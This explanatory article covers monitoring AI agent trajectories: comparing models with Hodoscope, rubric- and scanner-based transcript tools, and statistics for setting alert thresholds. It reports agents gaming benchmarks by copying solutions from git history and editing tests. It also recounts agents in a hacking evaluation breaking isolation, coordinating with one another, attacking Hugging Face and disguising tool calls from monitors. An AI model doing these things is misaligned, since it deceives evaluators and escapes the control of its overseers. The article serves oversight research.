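First, a language model summarises every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary must leave out file and project names but mention any failure. For example, a command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". Without this step, actions would group by project rather than by purpose. An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

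Next, the software estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. It puts a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps. If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the resulting density of group $g$ at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

Suppose the shop tries three models, and their densities at one point on the map are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. The first model's density exceeds the average of the other two by $0.30 - 0.03 = 0.27$, so this kind of action is distinctive of it. Because these are densities, rescaling the map would change the size of the difference but not its sign.

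A reviewer can look at the map, where the group's distinctive regions appear in red, or read a ranked list. The list begins with an action from the most distinctive region. After that, each action $i$ at position $x_i$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $S$ contains the actions already chosen. The weight $w$ lies between 0.1 and 1 where the group is overrepresented and between 0 and 0.1 elsewhere. An action with weight 0.9 at a distance of 0.1 from one already on the list scores 0.09, while an action with weight 0.4 at a distance of 1.5 scores 0.6 and comes first. This keeps the reviewer from reading twenty copies of the same behaviour.

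Summarising is the main expense. For 11,855 actions from coding agents, the whole procedure cost about $35. Cheaper models did about as well.

### What the comparison found

Hodoscope's developers used it to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which most of a software project's code is removed and an agent has to write it again. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, showed a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's stored history. The benchmark's maintainers had left the original code in that history, and the agent was copying it.

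After the developers reported the problem, the maintainers removed the history and evaluated the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its runs took almost four times as long, which fits with it having skipped the work before. Four other models' scores fell by about 12.5 points each. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. If so, the four models each solved two fewer tasks, which might be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer, down from eight to three.

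The developers also measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. They added two known problems, GPT-5's edits to tests on ImpossibleBench and iQuest-Coder-V1's use of `git log` on SWE-bench. They repeated each measurement ten times, each time with a random half of the actions. The table gives the average position of the first case, with the standard deviation where the paper reports one.

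| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| No use of density | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| No summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

Reading actions at random finds misbehaviour about as quickly as one would expect from its frequency. Under the developers' rules, 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 counted as misbehaviour, so someone reading at random should find a case after about six actions.

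The row without group comparison is the most relevant to an operator who has only one agent. That version ranks an agent's frequent actions higher. It did almost as well as the full method on Commit0 and SWE-bench, because the misbehaviour formed a dense cluster within the agent's own runs. A search that began with rare actions would have reached it late. The comparison made a large difference on ImpossibleBench, where only 1.1% of actions were edits to tests. Without it, the first case came at position 62 on average, with a standard deviation of 72, so a reviewer could have found one much sooner or much later.

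These figures depend on two choices. The first is the target group. The developers counted positions only within the group where they expected to find the misbehaviour. On Commit0, they chose MiniMax-M2.5 because it was the best-performing model with downloadable weights at the time. On ImpossibleBench, they chose the runs on impossible tasks, and on SWE-bench they chose iQuest-Coder-V1, whose exploit was already public. A reviewer who doesn't know where to look has to read from every group's list. With 15 models on Commit0, that could mean reading 15 actions instead of one, which is still very little. The developers also confined random sampling to the target group, so it had the same advantage.

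The second choice is the rule for recognising a confirmed case. On ImpossibleBench, any edit to a test file counted, which is reasonable because no honest solution can pass those tests. On SWE-bench, any `git log` or `git show` command counted, and on Commit0, so did any command from a slightly longer list of those that read the history. The paper argues that these rigid rules miss other forms of cheating, so the true first case might come even earlier. But the rules for history commands also count innocent uses, so the true first case could also come later.

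The developers also wrote the SWE-bench rule for the kind of behaviour that Hodoscope had revealed. The test therefore measures how quickly a reviewer working through the list reaches a known problem, but it can't measure how many other problems the list would miss. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem, and a capable judge model had classified one of these `git log` commands as routine.

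### Single events and harmless habits

If a planted email made the support agent refund one stranger, once, the refund would be hard to find by comparing runs. The Hodoscope paper acknowledges that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. Summarising could make the refund even harder to detect. If the shop's summaries left out names and amounts, a refund to the buyer and one to a thief might both become "Issued a refund / For resolving a complaint" and be plotted at the same point. A rule that checks the recipient's bank card would catch the thief at the first attempt.

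Harmless differences between agents are much more common. In Dar's data, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed tool calls were searches that found nothing, while the Gemini models' calls mostly failed because they hit file size limits or looked for files that didn't exist. Differences like these would show up as distinctive regions on a map, although none is misbehaviour.

Dar also looked for unusual runs directly, by estimating from each agent's runs how often one kind of step follows another and then picking out the least likely runs. In these runs, the agents had looked in unusual places, such as test files and templates, and most ended with a correct decision that the code was not in production use. Some rare patterns were still worth reading. Runs that reached the limit of 20 steps contained two to three times the usual share of searches for where a name is defined, which suggests a fault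 in the search tool rather than in the models.

A harmless difference takes less effort to dismiss in Hodoscope than a false alarm does in an ordinary monitor, because the reviewer can read a few actions and dismiss the whole cluster. This advantage shrinks when the groups differ everywhere, as they might after a change of model. The reviewer then has many clusters to dismiss and may dismiss a bad one along with the rest.

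### Misbehaviour that the whole group shares

If every group does the same wrong thing equally often, that behaviour has the same density in each group and $\Delta_g$ is zero. For example, if the shop's instructions contain an outdated sentence about two-day delivery, three different models would all make the false promise, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Shared errors can arise even without a shared instruction. All four of Dar's models were wrong about the same 574 warnings, when about 120 would be expected if each model erred independently at its own rate. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single software project whose labels may be wrong. Without that project, the models shared 309 errors, against about 65 expected. Monitoring how the models investigated warnings wouldn't have helped much either. Pairs that reached opposite verdicts had investigated the warning in almost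 the same way as pairs that agreed, and the two groups differed in similarity by only 0.022. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but one reported a vulnerability and the other dismissed it.

A different comparison can sometimes reveal what the first one misses. On ImpossibleBench, Hodoscope's developers compared GPT-5's behaviour on ordinary tasks with its behaviour on impossible ones. This would reveal edits to tests even if every other model cheated in the same way. But someone must first suspect that the condition matters. The shop, for example, would find its delivery problem if it removed the old sentence for half of its test emails, but only someone who had already found the sentence would think to do that.

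The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how large a misbehaving group can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an investigation by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the tasks' automatic scorer worked.

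METR didn't test a monitor that compares agents with their peers, so how one would have performed has to be inferred from METR's counts. Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 58% attacked, so a monitor that treated the less common behaviour as suspicious would have flagged the 500 or so that didn't. It would have done worse on the afternoon of 11 July, when the vast majority of agents using the board were taking part in the attack.

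If all the agents are the comparison group, however, the attack would have looked rare, since the attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents if OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Many harmless behaviours would also have looked rare among so many runs. Comparing the board's users with the other agents would have made the attack stand out more clearly, but an investigator would already have to know about the board to form that group.

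Comparison with peers works best when the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the board. METR checked 30 randomly chosen trajectories and found that 9 of the agents had received work from that agent, sometimes through intermediaries. The 700 attackers therefore did not all decide independently that attacking was acceptable. The records weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but any monitor that reads trajectories would have read the false command.

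OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, so any message between them was a breach, however many agents sent them. A written rule against such messages would have worked without a comparison group.

Operators can also look for behaviour common to all runs instead of behaviour that distinguishes some of them. Dar reports that users of Taxi, which sorts agents' steps into clusters, noticed a large cluster of failed searches. A tool had been returning "no matches" for valid searches. The agents had worked around it and often finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty, but the size and uniformity of the cluster revealed the problem. Dar presents this as an anecdote, and any search through common behaviour has the weakness that most large clusters are the agent's ordinary work.

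### Tools that need a question first

Other tools for reading trajectories start with something the user wants to find. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, searches runs for whatever the user describes in a rubric, a written statement of what should count as a match. Language models read the runs and apply the rubric, and Docent can then group the results. Transluce advises users who don't know exactly what they want to start with something general, such as "cases of cheating", and refine it after seeing the first results. Docent also has an agent that plans an analysis and writes a report. Transluce recommends telling the agent which comparison to make and what "failure" or "regression" means for those runs.

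A difference in scores can signal that something has changed between two versions of a model. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes how Transluce used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the benchmark Terminal-Bench, although the surrounding software was the same. If the newer version had cheated to reach the same score, there would have been no drop to investigate.

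Inspect Scout, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, uses scanners, which are functions that each check a transcript for a particular signal. Existing scanners detect refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and calls to tools that don't exist. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* sets out seven stages. The user defines the purpose, organises the transcripts, reads some of them, narrows the question to concrete signals, designs a scanner, checks it against known answers and uses the results.

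These tools can measure how often a behaviour occurs, which Hodoscope's list can't. The list is designed to move on after each find. On ImpossibleBench, its first 20 entries contained only 1.2 confirmed cases on average, out of nearly 300 in the full set. A rubric or scanner can cover every run once somebody knows what to look for. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used language-model reviewers in this way to look for cheating in its evaluations, because it had too many transcripts for people to read.

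AISI's method can also catch unexpected behaviour, because its third stage recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before settling on the signals. It suggests choosing those transcripts by length or by whether the agent passed. MiniMax-M2.5's copied solutions on Commit0 came from runs that passed, and they took less time than honest work. A user who read only failed or unusually long runs would probably have missed them, whereas the first entry on Hodoscope's list pointed to the commands that read the history.

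## Setting an alert threshold on unlabelled scores

A monitor that sends alerts or stops runs needs a threshold because it must decide about each trajectory as it arrives, whereas a reviewer working down a ranked list of actions can stop when time runs out. Suppose the shop gives each of its support agent's trajectories an anomaly score from 0 to 1. After the first day it has 1,000 scores, and nobody has checked which trajectories were normal. The shop wants to know whether 0.7 would be a sensible threshold.

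### What the choice depends on

A justified threshold rests on the distribution of normal scores, the share of trajectories that are anomalous, and the costs of misses and false alarms. The distribution of normal scores determines the false alarm rate $\alpha$ at any threshold. Let $\pi$ be the share of anomalous trajectories and $\beta$ the detection rate, another name for recall. Then

$$\text{flagged share} = \pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

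Without labels, the shop can observe only the share of trajectories flagged. Suppose 54 of the 1,000 trajectories score above 0.7. There could be 5 anomalies, of which the monitor caught 90%, and a false alarm rate of 5%. There could also be 50 anomalies, all caught, and a false alarm rate of 0.45%. Precision is about 8% in the first case and 92% in the second. Another month of unlabelled scores wouldn't help, because both explanations predict about 54 flags a day. If the shop knew how normal trajectories score, it could estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it from the total. At a false alarm rate of 5%, for example, normal traffic would account for about 50 of the 54 flags.

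The costs determine how much precision the shop needs. Suppose having someone read a trajectory costs $1, and reading an anomalous one in time prevents a $45 loss. Reading then pays when the probability of an anomaly exceeds 1/45, or about 2%. Even at 8% precision, 54 readings cost $54 and prevent about $200 of losses. If automatically stopping a run by mistake costs the shop $20 in goodwill, stopping pays only when the probability exceeds 20/(20 + 45), or 31%. The shop should therefore set a higher threshold for stopping than for alerting. It should set each threshold using the probability that a trajectory scoring just at that threshold is anomalous, which is normally lower than the average over everything flagged.

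### Five anomalies in a thousand

The case with 5 anomalies is more worrying because false alarms outnumber catches even though 90% detection and a 5% false alarm rate sound good. This happens because the 5% rate applies to 995 normal trajectories. To reach 50% precision while still catching 4.5 of the 5 anomalies, the shop would have to limit false alarms to 4.5, a rate of about 0.45%.

Checking a false alarm rate as low as 0.45% takes more normal data than the shop's first day provides. On average, about 2,200 normal trajectories will include ten that score above the threshold, and an estimate based on ten cases still has a standard error of about a third of its value. Testing every step separately raises the false alarm rate per trajectory. With ten independent steps per trajectory and a 0.45% false alarm rate at each step, about 4.4% of normal trajectories would set off an alarm.

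Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same arithmetic for computer break-ins. In his example, a small installation writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. A detector that catches every one of them needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches a more realistic 70% at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. The false alarm rate affects this share far more than the detection rate does, so reducing false alarms may matter more than catching a few more anomalies.

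Axelsson also asked how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. This complicates the cost calculation above, because reading 54 trajectories to find four or five bad ones is worth the money only if the person still reads the later ones carefully. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the two bad responses to a low base rate: acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes the system useless.

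Agent monitors seem to face the same difficulty. Snowflake, a data platform company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in a snapshot of internal data. The detector looks mainly for people who use agents for computer attacks or other unauthorised purposes. The reviewers confirmed 21 detections, a precision of 3.4%. They judged 561 sessions to be authorised engineering and security work, classed 2 as candidate detections and marked 26 as needing more context. If all 28 open cases were real, precision would rise to 8%.

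These figures come from the vendor, Snowflake, which doesn't present them as production accuracy. The detector selected the sessions for review, and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector examined. The false alarm rate would be about 0.6%, which is quite good, if it examined 100,000 sessions, but nearly 6% if it examined 10,000.

Raising the threshold might not have helped much, because a threshold can't separate two groups of trajectories that receive the same scores. Most of the flagged sessions involved legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks, and Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context.

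### Percentiles

The easiest threshold to compute is a percentile of the scores already collected. *K⁴* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding anomalies in computer logs, calls this the straightforward solution when there are no labels and gives the 95th percentile as an example. If the collected scores are all normal, the 95th percentile gives a false alarm rate of 5% on similar new data, or about 50 false alarms a day for the shop.

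A percentile threshold computed from unlabelled scores fixes only the share of scores flagged, so flagging the top 1% of 1,000 daily scores produces ten alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. If 50 anomalies rank at the very top one day, all ten alerts are correct, but the monitor misses the other 40, and the shop can't tell this from the number of alerts.

Applying yesterday's cut-off to today's scores partly solves this, because a day with more anomalies can then produce more alerts. But if 5% of yesterday's trajectories were anomalous and scored highest, the 99th percentile fell among the anomalies, so fifty similar anomalies today would again produce about ten alerts.

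Chen and colleagues' method avoids this problem by training only on normal logs, which somebody has to supply. They suggest dropping log entries that contain words such as "error" or "fatal", along with the entries around them, and having a person check a few hundred sequences. Keyword filtering suits server software that labels its faults, but it would leave the support agent's false delivery promise in the training data, because the agent reports no error when it makes such a promise.

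A few hundred sequences may also be too few. In one of Chen and colleagues' detailed examples, training on 500 samples gave an AUC of 0.651, and catching 95% of anomalies meant flagging 71.5% of normal samples, although they describe performance with 500 samples as strong. The false alarm rate fell to 18.7% with 5,000 samples and 2.8% with 20,000. The shop would need 20 days to collect 20,000 trajectories, and with 5 anomalies in 1,000, a 2.8% false alarm rate would still mean a precision of only about 15%.

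### Standard deviations

Another common rule flags any score more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, traces this rule to Shewhart's work of 1930. With $k = 3$, known as 3 sigma, it flags 0.13% of normal trajectories if their scores follow a bell curve. Anomaly scores often don't follow one. Chen and colleagues note that density-based detectors tend to produce scores that resemble an exponential distribution, which has a longer right tail.

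When the shape is unknown, Cantelli's inequality gives the most that can lie at or beyond the threshold, whatever the distribution:

$$P(S \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the normal scores. The false alarm rates compare as follows.

| Threshold | Bell curve | Exponential | Cantelli's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 2.3% | 5.0% | 20% |
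| 3 sigma | 0.13% | 1.8% | 10% |

On 1,000 normal trajectories, a 3-sigma threshold could therefore produce one false alarm, 18, or as many as 100. It produces 100 if 90% of the trajectories score a third of a standard deviation below the mean and the other 10% score three standard deviations above it, exactly at the threshold.

The shop computes the mean and standard deviation from all its trajectories, including the anomalous ones, which raise both. Suppose the score were a perfect detector of the false delivery promise, giving 1 to the 20% of trajectories that contain it and 0 to the others. The mean would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, which puts the 3-sigma threshold at 1.4, above the highest possible score, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. By the same inequality, no group that makes up more than 10% of the data and shares one score can exceed the 3-sigma threshold,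 however extreme that score is.

Amazon's cloud business publishes starting values of this kind for agents. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at 2 sigma and a critical alert at 3 sigma on measures such as tokens per session and the frequency of tool calls. For four specific problems it gives multiples:

| Problem | Starting threshold |
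|---|---|
| Token use in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average |
| A burst of tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth in stored memory | 2 times per hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS offers these as reasonable starting points and doesn't report their false alarm rates. When the distribution is unknown, a threshold set at a multiple of the average is no safer than one set at a number of standard deviations. For a quantity that can't be negative, up to a fifth of sessions can reach five times the average, and up to a third can reach three times. If token use followed an exponential distribution, about 0.7% of sessions would reach five times the average and about 5% would reach three times.

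Most of the values also require historical data. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold, because detectors built on too little data produce false positives that undermine confidence in the whole system. The memory threshold is the exception, since it can be set relative to the size of an agent's memory an hour earlier.

The number of sessions matters as well as the number of weeks. In two weeks the shop's agent handles 14,000 emails, so about 60 normal trajectories would fall beyond a threshold with a 0.45% false alarm rate. An agent with 20 sessions a day would have 280 sessions in that time, and only one or two would fall beyond the threshold.

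AWS chose these values to control costs, and they suit that purpose. An agent stuck in a loop uses far more tokens than usual, and an operator may want to know about the expense even when the work is legitimate. The values don't help detect a false delivery promise, because a reply containing one costs no more than a truthful reply.

### Extrapolating the tail

A team with 1,000 scores cannot directly estimate a threshold that only one normal trajectory in 10,000 would exceed. It can instead use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate the threshold by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to anomaly detection because most existing approaches relied on thresholds set by hand or on assumptions about the data's distribution.

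Their method, peaks over threshold, starts with a preliminary cut-off $u$, such as the 98th percentile. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which the highest scores exceed $u$. This distribution has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. If a share $p_u$ of the scores exceeds $u$ and the operator wants a share $\alpha$ to exceed the final threshold $\tau$, then

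$$\tau = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{p_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) reports settings that were fixed in advance, without labels. The method models the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 excesses, and the target is for 1% of scores to exceed the final threshold. At 2%, it takes 1,500 scores to collect 30 excesses, which is a day and a half of data for the shop. The threshold falls at the median of the excesses, well inside the observed data, so the method hardly extrapolates with these settings.

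Real extrapolation is riskier. Suppose the shop has 30 excesses above $u = 0.60$ with a scale of 0.05, and wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The threshold is 0.75 if $\xi = 0$ (using the formula's limit) and 0.84 if $\xi = 0.3$. With 30 excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.18, so the shop can't reliably tell these two values of $\xi$ apart. If it chooses 0.75 and $\xi$ is really 0.3, it will get more than twice as many false alarms as planned. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination in data streams, notes that the method can in principle reach false alarm rates below $1/N$ for $N$ normal scores, but doesn't test this. It evaluates rates of 1% and 0.1%.

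That paper fits the curve to normal scores only. On unlabelled scores, anomalies are especially likely to distort the fit because it uses only the highest scores, where anomalies should be. If 0.5% of the shop's trajectories are anomalous and score highest, they make up a quarter of the top 2%. They make the fitted tail heavier than the tail of normal scores, which raises the threshold. If 5% were anomalous, every score used in the fit could be an anomaly, and the curve would contain no information about normal behaviour.

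A variant called block maxima divides the data into blocks and fits a distribution to the highest score in each. It has the same problem, because with blocks of 100 trajectories and 0.5% contamination, about 39% of the blocks contain at least one anomaly.

Extreme value theory also assumes that the tail stays the same after the fit. Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, found that two detectors couldn't follow changes of trend in data on water quality and online payments. Their errors rose when the trend changed, so the peaks-over-threshold method raised false alarms. An overnight model update could cause false alarms at the shop in the same way. The method in the spacecraft paper recomputes its threshold as new data arrive, which can help with gradual change.

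### Estimating how much is anomalous

If an operator knows roughly what share of trajectories is anomalous, it can flag that share. Boggia and colleagues list this as one of three ways to turn scores into labels, along with peaks over threshold and a labelled validation set. If the estimated share is exactly right, the number of flags equals the number of anomalies, so there are as many misses as false alarms. A wrong estimate limits performance however good the score is. If the operator assumes that 2% of 1,000 trajectories are anomalous and the true share is 0.5%, it flags 20, of which at most 5 can be anomalous. If it assumes 0.5% and the true share is 5%, it can't catch more than a tenth of the anomalies.

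Some researchers estimate the share from the data. *Blind Localization and Clustering of Anomalies in Textures* (2024), which looks for defects in images of materials, sorts the images into clusters and treats the one with the lowest average anomaly score as normal. That cluster's share of the images becomes the estimated share of normal cases. This estimate is plausible when all the images show the same kind of material. The support agent's normal trajectories, however, would probably form several clusters, such as refunds, delivery questions and requests for gift ideas. If delivery questions scored lowest and made up 40% of the emails, the method would label the other 60% anomalous.

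*Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) instead tracks how examples rank while the detector trains, and reports thresholds close to the true share of anomalies. The three datasets it illustrates contain 31.6%, 9.6% and 2.5% anomalies. A small error matters more when anomalies are rarer. An estimate one percentage point too high barely affects a dataset with 31.6% anomalies, but it would triple the shop's flags from 5 to 15.

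The elbow rule sets the threshold at a bend in the sorted scores and assumes a visible gap between normal and anomalous scores. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022), which scores points by how central they are in the data, describes the rule as practical when two straight lines fit the sorted values well, and much more ambiguous otherwise. The paper calls it too hopeful to expect a universal answer to choosing a threshold, and notes that in practice people change thresholds when the data or company policy changes.

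Contamination can also make the scores themselves less accurate, before anyone chooses a threshold. Boggia and colleagues trained a detector on water-quality data with and without the anomalous readings, which made up 1.43% of the training set. Including them lowered the detector's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for random ones, from 0.760 to 0.631. On credit-card data with 0.19% anomalies, the drop was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

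### As many as people can read

The shop can also base the threshold on its reviewers' time. If a reviewer has an hour a day and needs two minutes per trajectory, the shop can flag the 30 highest scores each day. This is still a percentile threshold, the top 3%, but the shop can derive it from known reviewing time without claiming that it controls false alarms.

If the top 30 contain 4.5 of the day's 5 anomalies, precision is 15%. Thirty trajectories chosen at random would contain 0.15 anomalies on average. This approach therefore depends on a good ranking and on being able to wait until the end of the day to review anomalies. To raise alerts sooner, the shop could use the previous day's thirtieth-highest score as the threshold, but a day with many high scores could then produce 200 alerts when the reviewer has time to read only 30.

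The reviewer's verdicts are labels, so after a week the shop can estimate the monitor's precision. To estimate how many anomalies the monitor misses, someone also has to read trajectories below the threshold. If a reviewer reads 30 of these at random and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of all trajectories below the threshold could still be anomalous, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.5% takes about 600 trajectories with no anomaly among them, or 20 hours of reading.

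### A few well-chosen labels

Reviewers can also choose what to read in order to improve the threshold, an approach called active learning. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *DQS*, tested it on simulated recordings of a car's powertrain, the parts that drive the wheels. They let data accumulate for 28 days and asked for 1, 5 or 10 labels on each of five days. After each round they chose the threshold that worked best on all the labels collected so far.

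The method picks recordings with varied anomaly scores to be labelled. It chooses the first at random. After that, it finds the unlabelled recording most similar to any labelled one and picks the recording least similar to that one. The table gives the F1 on separate test data, averaged over repeated runs.

| Threshold | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest unlabelled score | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
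| 1 label per round | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 5 labels per round | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 10 labels per round | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Best possible threshold | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The unlabelled threshold got worse as data accumulated because it is set at the highest score in a set of unlabelled recordings, and a larger set is more likely to contain an extreme anomaly that raises it. The detector was improving, as the last row shows, but the poor threshold cancelled nearly all of the gain. By day 28, using five labels per round (25 in total) recovered most of that gain.

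On day 1, labels did not help. Even the best possible threshold reached only 0.20 because the detector, like one monitoring a new agent, had seen too little data to produce useful scores.

The results also vary a lot between runs. On day 28, using 50 labels did worse than using 25, and with 50 labels, choosing recordings at random gave an F1 of 0.60, against 0.46 for the new method. When the researchers deliberately made 10% of the labels wrong, the new method's F1 rose to 0.57. They note that wrong labels on both sides of a threshold can cancel out, but the standard deviation of 0.23 with correct labels suggests that much of the difference is chance. The experiment is good evidence that a few labels can fix a bad threshold, but it tells us little about how to choose them.

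For the shop, the harder problem is finding an anomaly at all. If 0.5% of trajectories are anomalous, 25 chosen at random have only a 12% chance of including one. *Detecting the Undetectable* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier active-learning method for assuming that every round of labels contains at least one anomaly. The paper's method can continue training when a round contains none, but such a round can't show where anomalous scores begin.

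With a somewhat larger set of labels, an operator can get a statistical guarantee that limits a chosen risk. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses two thresholds. The monitor treats scores below the lower threshold as normal and scores above the upper one as anomalous, and it sends everything in between to an expert. The operator chooses which risk to limit (such as the false alarm rate), a tolerance for that risk, and a permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The procedure then tests many pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keeps those that pass, correcting for the number of pairs tested. If no pair passes, the monitor sends every case to the expert.

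To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold has a false alarm rate below 0.45%, the shop needs about 660 trajectories that a person has confirmed as normal, with none above the threshold, which takes 22 hours of reading. Testing 100 candidate thresholds with a simple correction raises the number to about 1,700. Many operators could label that many trajectories, but the guarantee covers only future trajectories that resemble the labelled ones.

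### The best threshold in hindsight

Many papers avoid the problem by trying every threshold on labelled test data and reporting the best F1. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) recommends this for comparing detectors fairly, which is reasonable because a good detector shouldn't lose to a bad one through an unlucky threshold. But an operator without labels can't find the best threshold. In Correia and colleagues' experiment, the gap on day 28 was between 0.68 and 0.04.

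Some researchers still use labels to set the threshold even though they recognise that labels are hard to get. Chen and colleagues call tuning a threshold on labels an unrealistic luxury in real deployments, yet they compute their own F1, precision and recall at the threshold that maximises F1. Han and colleagues choose the threshold with the best F1 on the evaluation data, although their method is meant for settings where labels are scarce.

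The best F1 also depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 99.7%. If this experiment used equal numbers of normal and anomalous samples, as several of theirs did, the false alarm rate was about 1.3%. If only 5 in 1,000 samples were anomalous, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 28%. The threshold with the best F1 would also change, and it would still not reflect what a miss or a false alarm costs the shop.

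The 2022 evaluation describes measures that don't depend on a threshold, such as the AUC, as more informative when the share of anomalies is unknown. These measures help an operator choose a detector but not a threshold. Chen and colleagues also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, which was 0.5% on Thunderbird. At the shop's base rate, that would give a precision of about 49%, which the shop could compare directly with its reviewers' time. To find that threshold for its own agent, the shop would again need labelled anomalies.

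## Detecting change from the first session onward

To set a threshold for single trajectories, the shop needed to know how normal trajectories score or to label a few hundred trajectories. It can check whether today's trajectories still resemble earlier ones without either. Each session (one run of the agent) yields one trajectory and one anomaly score, which the monitor compares with earlier scores. Statisticians call this change detection. Some of its methods limit false alarms from the first session, while the monitor is still learning what is usual. But they react only to change, so they may miss an agent that has misbehaved since its first email.

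### The set-up phase and the monitoring phase

Factories have dealt with a similar problem for a century. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, trace statistical process monitoring to 1924, when Walter Shewhart drew up a control chart for an AT&T production site. A control chart plots a measurement, such as the width of a bolt, over time and marks an upper and a lower limit. A point outside the limits raises an alarm. Engineers call a process "in control" as long as it shows only its ordinary variation.

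Engineers use a control chart in two phases, which Jiang and Yang (2026) define in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*. In Phase I (set-up), they collect and screen reference data, then estimate the control limits. In Phase II (monitoring), they compare each new observation with those limits. Because the limits are estimated from a finite sample, a chart can raise false alarms more or less often than intended.

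Chang and Ghafariasl give the usual guideline as 100 to 125 set-up observations, but newer charts can need more. *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner, 2021) finds a set-up sample of about 200 to 300 appropriate for tracking dozens of measurements at once. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (Tran, 2026) recommends at least 100 groups of five or ten measurements each.

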